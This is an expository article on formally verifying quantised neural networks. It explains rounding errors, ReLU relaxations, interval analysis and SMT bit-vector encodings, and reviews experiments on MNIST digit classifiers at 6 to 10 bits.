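# Formal verification of quantised neural networks: rounding, ReLU boundaries and changed classifications

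## How rounding can change a network's decision

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically, rather than by testing, that the network has some property for every input in a stated set. According to Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the property researchers study most is robustness. A network is robust if small changes to an input leave the output class unchanged. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. This sum, the pre-activation, then passes through a simple function, usually ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A classifier outputs one score per class, and the argmax rule picks the class with the highest score.

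Most verifiers analyse the real-valued network, an idealised version that uses exact real arithmetic. Phones and cars often run a quantised network instead, whose weights and activations (the neurons' outputs) are low-precision numbers, usually integers of 4 to 10 bits with a scale factor. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) calculate in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that moving from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. But the two versions are different functions, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *QVIP* that robustness of either one does not imply robustness of the other.

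### One layer in integer arithmetic

Quantisation uses a scale factor s, the size of one step. To store a real number x, the software divides x by s, rounds to the nearest integer and adds an integer offset, which many schemes set to 0. It then clamps the result, replacing any value outside the format's range with the nearest integer in that range. A fixed-point number is an integer read as a multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/16.

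Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, give an 8-bit example with a step of 0.1 and an offset of 10. The number 3.75 becomes 48, which reads back as 3.8, an error of 0.05. The number 30 would need the integer 310, which exceeds the format's maximum of 255, so it is clamped to 255 and reads back as 24.5, an error of 5.5. Rounding alone causes an error of at most half a step, but the error from clamping has no such limit. A designer can avoid clamping by enlarging the step, but this makes rounding coarser for all other values.

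Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, described the layer that Google's TensorFlow Lite adopted. It multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs and adds the products and a 32-bit bias in a 32-bit accumulator. The total is in units of the weight step times the input step, but the next layer takes inputs in units of the output step. The layer therefore multiplies the total by a constant (weight step times input step, divided by output step), rounds the result to an integer and clamps it to the range 0 to 255. ReLU needs no separate operation here, because a clamp whose lower limit represents zero already removes negative values.

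Suppose a neuron uses a step of 1/16 for its weights, inputs and output. Its weights are 8 and −12 (that is, 0.5 and −0.75), its inputs are 10 and 2, and it has no bias. The integer sum is 80 − 24 = 56. Rescaling divides this by 16 and gives 3.5, which represents the exact real-valued answer, 3.5/16 = 0.21875. The output must be an integer, so the layer rounds 3.5 to 4, which represents 0.25. The sum is exact as long as the accumulator does not overflow, so error enters once when the software rounds the weights, biases and inputs, and again each time a layer rounds its result.

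The rounding rule also matters, and papers differ on which one they use. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, model a layer that always rounds down, so the neuron above would output 3. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, round to the nearest integer and send ties to the even one, which gives 4. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, follow the PyTorch framework's order of operations, with separate offsets for weights, inputs and outputs, and argue that earlier verifiers modelled simpler schemes than those used in practice. A bit-exact description reproduces every rounding and clamp the device performs, so a description with the wrong tie rule is not bit-exact,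 even if it is right almost everywhere.

### What a verifier has to prove

A network is robust at radius ε around an input if every input within distance ε receives the same class. Distance usually means the largest difference in any single input value, so two images are within distance 2 if no pixel differs by more than 2. To break ties between scores, Lechner and colleagues choose the tied class with the lowest index.

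The inputs of a quantised network are integers, so the region around an input holds finitely many points, but there can still be far too many to run one by one. For an image of 784 pixels, a radius of 2 allows up to five values per pixel, which gives up to about 10^548 images.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time, as defined in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). Complete verifiers tend to use a general-purpose solver. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers or bit strings can be satisfied. If the formula describes an input in the region that receives a different class, and no such input exists, the network is robust in that region. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimises a linear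 goal under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to integers. A verifier can use it to find the smallest lead that the winning class has anywhere in the region.

A verifier is sound only relative to a description of the network, so one that is sound for the real-valued network can still give a verdict that is false for the integer program on the device. A major reason people still verify the real-valued network is that doing so takes less computation. Albarghouthi remarks that machine arithmetic is harder for solvers than linear arithmetic over the reals.

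### Rounding, ReLU and argmax

Rounding is a step function, so two almost equal values can round to different results. With a step of 0.25, every value between −0.125 and 0.125 becomes 0, so 0.124 rounds to 0 while 0.126 rounds to 0.25. These steps also multiply the cases that a verifier has to consider. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen count two linear pieces in an ordinary ReLU and 2^8 in its 8-bit version.

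ReLU is continuous, even at its kink at zero, so an error e in the pre-activation changes the output by at most |e|. For example, an error of −0.05 in a pre-activation of 0.03 changes the output by only 0.03, from 0.03 to 0. Crossing zero does alter the activation pattern, the record of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) notes that a ReLU network is locally an affine function (a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant) while this pattern stays fixed. When a neuron switches off, its term disappears and a different formula describes the network. If the bounds show that a neuron is on throughout the region, a verifier can replace its ReLU with the identity function and avoid a case split. However, a neuron whose real-valued pre-activation is always positive but sometimes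 below half a step is always on in the real-valued network, yet outputs 0 for some inputs in the quantised one.

Argmax is discontinuous because its output is a discrete class. When the two highest scores are nearly equal, a very small change in them can reverse their order and change the class.

For example, suppose the quantisation step is 0.25 and a hidden neuron has the value 0.12. Class 1's score is 4 times the hidden value, and class 2's score is always 0.25. The real-valued network scores class 1 at 0.48, so it outputs class 1. In the quantised network, 0.12 rounds to 0, which turns the neuron off and reduces class 1's score to 0, so the network outputs class 2. The rounding error was only 0.12, less than half a step, but the weight of 4 increased it to 0.48 in the score, about twice class 1's original lead of 0.23.

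Rounding can also switch a neuron on. In a 4-bit example from Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, with a step of 1/15, the input is 0.7, the weight 0.9 and the bias −0.63. The real pre-activation is exactly 0, so class 1 loses to a rival with a constant score of 0.01. Measured in steps, the input is 10.5, which rounds to 11, and the weight is 13.5, which rounds to 14. The pre-activation becomes 154/225 − 0.63, or about 0.054, which rounds to one full step, 0.067, and class 1 wins. The input and weight both lie halfway between steps, so the result here depends on how ties are rounded, which many descriptions of quantisation leave out. Under the ties-to-even rule, the input would become 10 and the pre-activation about −0.008, so the neuron would stay off and the class would not change.

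### The margin test

We can check whether rounding could change the decision by comparing the rounding errors with the margin, which is the winning class's score minus a competing class's score. *MCEL* (2026) uses the margin to measure how much disturbance a quantised network tolerates before its prediction is at risk. Lauter and Volkova (2020) observe in *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* that rounding error can change the class when the network's confidence is low.

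Let the real-valued scores be y₁ for the winner and y₂ for a rival, with margin m = y₁ − y₂. Suppose that quantisation moves the winner's score by at most δ₁ and the rival's by at most δ₂. In the worst case the winner drops to y₁ − δ₁ while the rival climbs to y₂ + δ₂, so the quantised margin is at least

(y₁ − δ₁) − (y₂ + δ₂) = m − (δ₁ + δ₂).

If m exceeds δ₁ + δ₂, this is positive, so the winner still beats that rival. If the inequality holds against every rival, the class cannot change. The inequality has to be strict, since equality allows a tie. Carrying a robustness proof over to the quantised network requires the same inequality to hold at every input in the region, with error bounds that are valid there.

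In the example, rounding can change the hidden value by up to half a step, 0.125, and the weight of 4 makes δ₁ = 0.5. The score of class 2 is exactly one step, so δ₂ = 0. The margin is 0.48 − 0.25 = 0.23, which is less than 0.5, so the test fails. The class does change here, but for some other hidden values in the same network the test fails and the class stays the same.

| Hidden value | Real scores | Margin | Rounded value | Quantised scores | Margin above 0.5? | Class changes? |
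|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.12 and 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 and 0.25 | No | No |
| 0.12 | 0.48 and 0.25 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 and 0.25 | No | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.60 and 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.00 and 0.25 | No | No |
| 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.00 and 0.25 | Yes | No |

At 0.15 the rounding error favours the winning class. The bound δ₁ limits the size of the error but not its direction, so the test has to assume the harmful direction. For this network, the class changes only for hidden values between 0.0625 and 0.125, while the test fails from 0 up to 0.1875. A failed test therefore means only that the class has not been proved to stay the same, and a verifier needs a further step to find out whether it changes.

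The test is also weak because it treats the two errors as unrelated. If class 2 scored 3 times the same hidden value instead of a constant, the bounds would be 0.5 and 0.375, and the test would require a margin above 0.875. But an error e in the hidden value adds 4e to one score and 3e to the other, so the margin changes by only e, which is at most 0.125. Bounding the change in the margin directly would therefore give a bound seven times tighter.

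### Passing intervals through a layer

The method that takes the least computation to bound a network's values over a whole region of inputs gives each neuron an interval [l, u] that contains every value it can take. Each layer's intervals are computed from those of the layer before. For a weighted sum, intervals are convenient to write as a centre and a radius. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input, and the new radius is the sum of the old radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

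If each input to the earlier neuron, with weights 8 and −12, can vary by one step, the inputs are 10 ± 1 and 2 ± 1. The weighted sum then has centre 56 and radius 8 + 12 = 20, so it lies in [36, 76], or [2.25, 4.75] after division by 16.

The next step, rounding, is easy to handle because it never reverses order. If a ≤ b, then round(a) ≤ round(b), so every value in [l, u] rounds to a value in [round(l), round(u)], which is [2, 5] in the example. The clamp and ReLU also preserve order, so the verifier only has to apply each operation to the two ends. Lechner and colleagues restrict their method to activation functions with this property. The restriction is necessary because the ends may not bound the output of other functions. Squaring, for instance, maps both ends of [−1, 1] to 1 but maps 0 to 0.

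Rounding can make an interval wider or narrower. With a step of 0.25, the interval [0.12, 0.13] becomes [0, 0.25], which is 25 times as wide, whereas [0.13, 0.37] shrinks to the single value 0.25. Each rounding widens an interval by at most one step. The network is robust in the region if the lower bound of the predicted class's output score is above the upper bound of every other class's score.

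This procedure is sound, but its intervals are often far too wide because it treats neurons that share inputs as independent. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that computes x + (−x), which is always 0. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 1], as though the two terms could vary separately. Lauter and Volkova call this the decorrelation effect and report that it occurs in neural network code.

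The loss compounds with depth. Consider layers of two neurons that compute the sum and the difference of their two inputs, with biases large enough to keep every neuron on. Apart from the constants, two such layers in a row double each input, since (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a. An input radius of r therefore becomes 2r, but the interval rule doubles the radius at each layer and gives 4r. After ten layers, the true radius is 32r and the computed one is 1,024r.

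Mao and colleagues prove the general version for networks without ReLU. The true radius is found by multiplying the weight matrices before taking absolute values, which lets terms of opposite sign cancel. Layer-by-layer intervals lose this cancellation because they take absolute values first. In such networks with freshly initialised weights, the ratio of the true radius to the computed one falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues also give an example of a small ReLU network that is robust because the rival's score minus the winner's is never above −0.3. The interval method gives an upper bound of 0.6 on that difference, which can't establish robustness because it is positive.

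Training a network specifically for interval analysis cannot remove all of the method's limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, show that for a one-dimensional dataset of just three points, no ReLU network of any shape allows interval analysis to prove all the robustness properties one could ask of it, although networks with those properties exist. Their theorem assumes real arithmetic. The properties it covers include robustness over regions that reach almost to the neighbouring class, so it does not rule out useful proofs at small radii.

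### Straight lines around an unstable neuron

Tighter methods track how a neuron's output depends on its input. For ReLU, this dependence is simple if u ≤ 0, when the output is 0, or if l ≥ 0, when the output equals the pre-activation. Unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, are harder because they may be on for some inputs in the region and off for others. An exact method has to consider both possibilities for each unstable neuron, so the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of such neurons.

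The alternative is a relaxation, a simpler set, usually bounded by straight lines, that contains every value the function can take. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, encloses the graph of ReLU in a triangle. With pre-activation c and output d, the three sides are

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, and d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

The last of these is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For l = −1 and u = 3, this gives d ≤ 0.75(c + 1). The relaxation is loosest at c = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to 0.75. In general, the gap at that point is −ul/(u − l), which shrinks as either bound approaches zero. Better bounds on the pre-activation therefore leave fewer neurons unstable and also tighten the triangles of the remaining unstable neurons.

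This triangle is the tightest convex set (one without dents or holes) around a single ReLU, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes. For whole networks, however, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports experiments in which even the best layer-by-layer relaxation of this kind gave loose bounds in every case considered. Looseness in one layer's bounds carries into the next, as it does with intervals, though it usually builds up more slowly.

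The triangle is also unsound for a quantised network, which is a more basic defect. When the hidden value of 0.12 rounds to 0, the pair c = 0.12, d = 0 violates d ≥ c and falls outside the triangle. The simplest fix is to let the rounded value lie anywhere within half a step of the unrounded one. Huang and colleagues bound the rounding operation this way before they deal with the clamp, while Debbas and colleagues enclose rounding and clamping together in a single pair of lines. Both enclosures must cover a step function, whose steps are large at 4 bits.

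## A digit classifier checked at 6 to 10 bits

To measure how often a verdict on the real-valued network is false for the quantised one, we need a method that verifies the quantised network correctly. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) introduced the first complete verifier for networks quantised to more than one bit. Earlier complete methods handled only binarised (one-bit) networks. Gradient-based searches worked on wider formats and could find a misclassified input, but they could not prove that none existed.

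### Robust with one or three fractional bits, but not with two

Robustness does not always change in one direction as precision falls, so a proof of robustness at 8 bits may not hold at 10 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues show this with a small network that has one input and two output scores. The second score equals the input. The first is a constant, which the network computes by multiplying 1/2 by 3/2, subtracting the result from 1, multiplying by 3/2 again and then multiplying by 8. In exact arithmetic the successive values are 3/4, 1/4, 3/8 and 3.

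All the weights and biases are multiples of 1/2, so every format in the example stores them exactly. Errors come only from rounding each layer's results, which drops the bits that do not fit the format.

| Fractional bits | Step | Times 3/2 | Subtracted from 1 | Times 3/2 | First score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3 |
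| Exact | none | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3 |

With two fractional bits, the only error is in the second multiplication, which rounds 3/8 down to 1/4. The last weight scales this 1/8 loss up to 1, so the score is 1 too low. With one fractional bit, the first multiplication loses 1/4, and subtracting its result makes the next value too high. The second multiplication reduces the excess to 1/8, which the last weight scales up to 1, so the score is 1 too high.

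All versions put the input 3/2 in class 1. If the input may vary by up to 1, the second score can reach 5/2. This exceeds the first score of 2 in the two-bit version, so that version is not robust. The one-bit and three-bit versions are robust because their first scores are 4 and 3. The results are reversed for the input 9/2, which belongs to class 2, if it may vary by up to 2. The second score is then at least 5/2, so the two-bit version is robust and the other two are not. The inputs that change the class in those two versions are not all the same, since 7/2 does so with one fractional bit but not with three.

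The margin test from the previous section fails for both coarse versions here, because rounding moves the first score by 1 at the input 5/2, where the exact margin is 1/2. Only one version changes class, because the two errors are in opposite directions. The direction can reverse from one precision to the next.

Rounding to the nearest value does not help. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that 5/16 rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 with one, two and three fractional bits. (The last of these is a tie that they round up.)

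### The network as a formula over bit strings

The verifier translates the whole network into one formula for an SMT solver. The variables are bit vectors, which are strings of bits of fixed length, and the operations are the ones a processor performs on such strings. Suppose the format has F fractional bits, and the weights w and the bias b are already stored as integers. Each neuron then contributes three equations:

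s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

t = b + (s shifted right by F places)

x = 0 if t is negative, M if t ≥ M, and t otherwise.

The first equation is the multiply-add. The product of two B-bit numbers can need 2B bits, and adding k products can need about log₂ k more, so the encoding gives the sum 2B + log₂ k bits to prevent overflow. For a neuron with 64 inputs in a 6-bit network, that is 18 bits.

The second equation does the rounding. An arithmetic right shift by F places discards the last F bits, which divides by 2^F and rounds down. The previous section's neuron has an integer sum of 56 (111000 in binary) and a step of 1/16, so F is 4 and the shift leaves binary 11, which is 3.

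The third equation expresses ReLU and the clamp together as two nested if-then-else expressions. The first tests the sign bit and the second compares t with the upper limit M. The networks in the study cap each neuron at 7, so M is 28 in a format with two fractional bits.

Giacobbe and colleagues describe the rounding as towards zero, but the arithmetic shift in the formula rounds down, which can give a different result for negative numbers. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the same step as rounding down. The difference can decide whether a neuron is on. With one fractional bit, a sum of −3 is divided by 2 to give −1.5, which becomes −1 if rounded towards zero and −2 if shifted. If the bias is 2, the neuron outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Because the formula contains the shift, its proofs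 apply to rounding down.

To check robustness, the verifier adds two more conditions: every pixel must lie within ε of the original image, and some rival class must score higher than the original class. Any solution therefore contains an image that changes the network's classification. A tie with a rival counts as keeping the original class. This matters more here than with real-valued scores, because the scores of a 6-bit network move in steps of 1/4, which makes ties much more likely. A device that breaks ties in favour of the lowest index could still return the rival.

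The encoding is bit-exact for this arithmetic. TensorFlow Lite adds a finer 32-bit bias before rescaling, and its scale factors need not be powers of two, so a proof about the bit-shift version may not hold for a network run in TensorFlow Lite.

### Regrouping long sums

Each neuron in the first hidden layer of the digit classifier adds up 784 products, one per pixel. Hardware adds them to an accumulator one at a time, and the obvious encoding is a chain of additions in the same order. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum into two halves, then split each half again, until single products remain. This gives a balanced tree about ten additions deep, compared with 783 for the chain. Both use the same number of additions, and they give the same integer because nothing overflows.

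With the chain, the SMT solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image on the 6-bit network and ran out of time on every image at 7 bits and above. Regrouping the chain into a tree cut the 6-bit median to 18 minutes and made the higher precisions feasible to check. The solvers Z3, CVC4 and Yices2 failed on the 6-bit network with either layout.

Giacobbe and colleagues report this effect without explaining it, but a likely reason is how Boolector works. According to Henzinger and colleagues, it first runs a quick local search and then falls back on bit-blasting, which replaces every bit with a true-or-false variable and every operation with logic gates. In the chain, a decision about the first product affects the total only after passing through hundreds of adders, each with its own carry bits, while in the tree it passes through ten. Most partial sums in the tree also depend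 on only a few inputs, so the solver can trace a contradiction there to a few variables.

The benefit depends on the software around the solver. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) compared sequential and balanced sums in their own tool and found very little difference in run time. They attribute this to the tool's simplification step, which rearranges sums before passing them to the solver.

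### 244 images at five precisions

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs, for a total of 890 neurons counting the inputs. Giacobbe and colleagues trained it in floating point, where it classified 94.7% of the test set correctly. They then rounded it to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 bits, with two to six fractional bits, so the step shrank from 1/4 to 1/64. The inputs kept 8 bits at every precision.

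They checked the first 300 test images, allowing each pixel to change by 1 grey level in the first 200 and by 2 in the other 100. Each check had a time limit of 16 hours. For the real-valued network they used Reluplex, a complete verifier for networks with ordinary ReLUs. Reluplex does not support ReLUs capped at 7, but two ordinary ReLUs can express the cap, since ReLU(7 − ReLU(7 − x)) equals x clamped to the range 0 to 7. Reluplex runs in floating point, and the comparison does not account for its rounding errors.

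At least one method timed out on 56 images, which left 244 with a verdict for every version of the network. The 56 are probably not typical. If images close to a class boundary take longer to decide, the verdicts disagree less often among the 244 than they would among all 300.

In the table, "attackable" means that some permitted change to the image produces the wrong class. The image counts follow from the published percentages.

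| Bits | Robust in real arithmetic, attackable once quantised | Attackable in real arithmetic, robust once quantised | Correct without any change | Robust | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61 (25.0%) | 8 (3.3%) | 73.4% | 69.7% | 18 min |
| 7 | 16 (6.6%) | 4 (1.6%) | 91.8% | 86.5% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 7 (2.9%) | 1 (0.4%) | 92.2% | 88.9% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 94.3% | 91.4% | 5 h 34 min |
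| 10 | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 95.5% | 91.4% | 8 h 58 min |

For the real-valued network, 91.4% of the images were robust. The 10-bit network had the same rate, but one image lost its robustness and another gained it, so comparing the two rates would have missed both errors. Each error is a single image, or 0.4% of the sample, and a larger sample could easily give a rate several times higher.

The non-monotonic behaviour of the small example also appeared in this classifier. Giacobbe and colleagues found images that were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, and images that were robust at 8 bits but attackable at 7.

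The 6-bit network misclassified 65 of the images (26.6%) before anyone changed a pixel. The robust share is below the accuracy at every precision, which suggests that the study counts a misclassified image as attackable. If so, the 6-bit network had correctly classified only 9 of its 74 attackable images before any change. At least 52 of the 61 images that make up the 25.0% in the first column would then have been misclassified from the start, and running the quantised network once on each would have shown this.

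The same subtraction gives 13 images at 7 bits, 8 at 8 bits, 7 at 9 bits, 10 at 10 bits and 8 for the real-valued network. On this reading, most of the loss at 6 bits was in ordinary accuracy, and the number of images classified correctly but not robustly hardly depended on precision. A robustness proof for the real-valued network is still false for the 6-bit network in all 61 cases, but that count does not show that rounding made a quarter of the images newly sensitive to small changes.

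### Run times and larger networks

Giacobbe and colleagues say the run time roughly doubles with each extra bit. The medians in the table rise by a factor of 30 over four bits, or about 2.3 per bit, but unevenly. The median time increases by a factor of five from 6 to 7 bits and by a factor of 1.6 from 9 to 10. Sena and colleagues saw a similar rise in run time with their tool up to about 15 bits, but almost none from 16 bits on. They suspect that the number of active neurons and the size of the input region predict the time better than the word length does.

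The method did not scale much beyond this network. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and 98.56% accuracy, it proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes, but timed out on every image at 7 bits and above. Reluplex also failed on the real-valued version, because of numerical instability. Henzinger and colleagues later found much faster encodings and proved that a general form of the problem is, under standard assumptions, harder than its real-valued counterpart.

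The encoding can also handle other properties. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a second network to predict students' mathematics scores, from 0 to 100, and asked how far its prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. They put two copies of the network into one formula, gave them students who were identical except for gender, and raised the permitted gap until the solver proved that no pair exceeded it. The largest gap was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, 16 at 8, 17 at 7 and 22 at 6. The average test error stayed between 4.1% and 4.6%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the increase. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner's 2019 preprint of the same paper gives 21 points at both 6 and 7 bits, so the exact figures at low precision are less certain than the trend.

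### Attacks that fail, and attacks that a search misses

Among the images for which both the real-valued and quantised networks were attackable, the attack found for the real-valued network failed on the quantised one in 8% of cases at 6 bits, 6% at 7, 10% at 8, and 20% at both 9 and 10. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that attacks have to be more targeted as precision rises, but the numbers of images are very small. The percentages match 1 image of 13 at 6 bits and 4 of 20 at 10 bits.

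They may also make transfer look too easy. The real-valued network misclassified 13 of the 244 original images, and each of those counts as an attack without any change to the image. If those 13 are among its 21 attackable images, only 8 attacks turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 4 failures would be half that number.

Later experiments on other networks did find that attacks transfer poorly. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) reports very poor transfer between full-precision and quantised models, and between quantised models of different bit widths. *David and Goliath* (2024) reports generally poor transfer from 32-bit floating-point networks to 16-bit and 8-bit integer ones, although the result varied with the network and the attack. One proposed cause is that rounding maps different values to the same integer,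 which can leave an attack with no effect. Another is that the gradients of the floating-point and integer versions point in different directions. In two sets of models they were at right angles, so knowing the direction that most damages one version doesn't help to find the direction that most damages the other.

Searching for attacks on the quantised network directly avoids the transfer problem, but the search can miss some. Giacobbe and colleagues tried an iterative gradient method, which repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that most increases the network's error. Their complete verifier showed that this search missed attacks on 3 images at 6 bits, 4 of the 33 attackable images at 7 bits, 2 images each at 8 and 9 bits, and none at 10 bits or in floating point. Gradients are less useful for finding attacks at low precision because a rounded function is flat almost everywhere,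 with jumps between the flat parts. A failed search is therefore weakest as evidence of robustness at low precision, where the real-valued verdict is also least reliable.

### Does quantisation make networks less robust?

The experiment confirms that a proof about the real-valued network may not hold for the quantised one. Quantisation did not always do harm, however, since at every precision some images were robust only after rounding.

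Other studies have found that quantisation can either reduce or improve robustness. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) finds quantised networks more vulnerable and attributes this to small input changes that grow from layer to layer until they push a value into a different rounding step. But its modified quantisation method, which limits this growth, made networks more robust than before. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024), robustness to weak attacks rose as the bit width fell. Under a 20-step gradient attack of one grey level, reducing the activations to 2 bits improved measured robustness by 33.47%. Part of that gain may be illusory, because the measure counts images on which an attack failed, and coarse rounding can make gradient attacks fail even when inputs that would change the classification still exist.

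Sena and colleagues avoid this problem by using a verifier. They checked small networks for two datasets, one of iris flowers and one of vowel images, at every word length from 6 to 32 bits. These networks use smooth activation functions, which the verifier replaces with lookup tables, so the results are not directly comparable with those for ReLU. Most properties had the same verdict at every word length, but ten of the iris properties did not. One held at 6 bits, failed at 7, held at 8, failed from 9 to 11 and held from 12 bits up. Another failed at every length from 8 to 31 bits and held at 32.

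Their explanation is that these properties are close to the limit of what the network can satisfy, because shrinking the input region made them safer and enlarging it made them less safe. This agrees with the margin test. All the iris properties held at 6 bits, but that is no reason to prefer 6 bits, since a very coarse network can be robust merely by rounding away differences between inputs, including differences that should affect its output.

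Rounding to 8 bits can leave almost all ordinary predictions unchanged. In *ProCerDCL* (2026), simulated 8-bit quantisation changed the class of 2 of 400 unmodified inputs. The experiment used a more careful scheme than one fixed step for the whole network: each output channel had its own weight scale, and 64 sample inputs were used to choose the ranges. *ProCerDCL* certifies behaviour under random changes with a stated probability, so its results don't show how often a worst-case proof still holds after rounding.

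The effect of bit width also depends on how the network was trained. Giacobbe and colleagues rounded a digit classifier after training, so its weights had never adapted to the coarser arithmetic, and at 6 bits both its accuracy and its robustness collapsed. Zhang and colleagues trained similarly small digit networks with quantisation already in place. Accuracy stayed about the same from 4 to 10 bits, but more bits could greatly improve robustness.

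## Bit-exact solving and its computational cost

The inputs differ from the original image by only one or two grey levels, so most neurons can take only a small part of their range of values. The bit-vector encoding of Giacobbe and colleagues still allows every neuron the full range. Henzinger and colleagues kept the encoding but used the narrower ranges to shorten the formula. Their verifier first bounds each neuron by passing intervals through the quantised network. They preferred intervals to linear relaxations because the upper clamp gives the activation function a second bend, which straight lines fit badly. The clamp also limits how wide an interval can become.

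### Three ways to shorten the formula

The original formula tests whether each neuron's rounded sum falls below, within or above the clamp's limits, but the intervals often rule out some of these cases. Suppose the limits are 0 and 63. If the sum lies in [−40, −3], the output is always 0, so the verifier writes 0 into the formula and drops both tests. If the sum lies in [5, 20], the output always equals the sum. The interval [−3, 20] still requires the test at zero. Only an interval that crosses both limits requires both tests. A network with 96 hidden neurons has up to 3^96 combinations of cases, or about 6 × 10^45, and each neuron whose case is known in advance divides that number by three.

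The intervals also show how many bits each sum needs. The earlier encoding allowed for the largest possible sum, which takes 19 bits for 64 inputs and 6-bit numbers, counting the sign. A sum that lies in [l, u] needs only

1 + log₂(max(|l|, |u|) + 1)

bits, rounded up. For the interval [−100, 300], this gives 10 bits.

The remaining saving comes from reusing multiplications. A layer multiplies each incoming value x by many weights. If one weight is 3 and another is 6, the formula can compute 3x once and shift the result left by one bit to get 6x, which is much simpler than a second multiplication. The verifier sorts the weights by absolute value and looks for any that equal an earlier weight, its negative, or a power of two times it. Low precision makes such matches common. Ignoring sign, every nonzero 6-bit weight is a power of two times one of the 16 odd numbers below 32, so a pixel that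 feeds 64 neurons must produce some matches.

### What the savings achieved at 6 bits

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier with the same layer sizes as in the earlier study, but they applied 6-bit quantisation during training. They took 100 test images for each radius, though the published percentages imply that only 96 to 99 counted, presumably because the network misclassified the others before any perturbation. An image counts as solved if the solver reached a verdict, robust or not, before the time limit. Lingeling and CaDiCaL are programs that can solve the true-or-false formula that Boolector produces by bit-blasting.

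| Radius | Images checked | Earlier encoding with Lingeling | Earlier encoding with CaDiCaL | Three savings with CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 (100%) |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 (94.9%) |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 (74.0%) |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 (55.7%) |

The median time per solved image fell to 5 seconds, from 8,803 seconds with Lingeling and 2,798 with CaDiCaL. The claimed speed-up of three orders of magnitude is based on the Lingeling figure. When both methods used CaDiCaL, the median fell by a factor of about 560 and the mean by a factor of 44, from 3,931 to 90 seconds. These figures cover only solved images, and the new method solved many that the old one could not, so the speed-up on any one image could well be larger.

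Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, was harder. At radius 1, the new method solved 76 of 87 images, while the earlier encoding with CaDiCaL solved 44. At radius 4, the new method solved 18 of 44 images and the earlier encoding solved none.

To find out which saving mattered most, Henzinger and colleagues switched off one part at a time and repeated the digit experiment.

| Version | Solved, out of 391 | Total time on solved images |
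|---|---|---|
| All three savings | 318 | 7.9 h |
| Without shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| Without minimal bit widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |
| Without clamp simplification | 88 | 83.2 h |

Almost all of the gain came from simplifying the clamps. The earlier encoding with CaDiCaL solved 115 of the same 391 images, so the other two savings made the results worse on their own. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that these two helped little because both add dependencies between variables, which could make Boolector's initial local search less effective.

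The method's dependence on clamp simplification probably also explains why it does much worse at radius 4. A larger radius widens every interval, so more intervals cross a clamp limit and fewer clamp tests can be removed.

### A truth table inside one neuron

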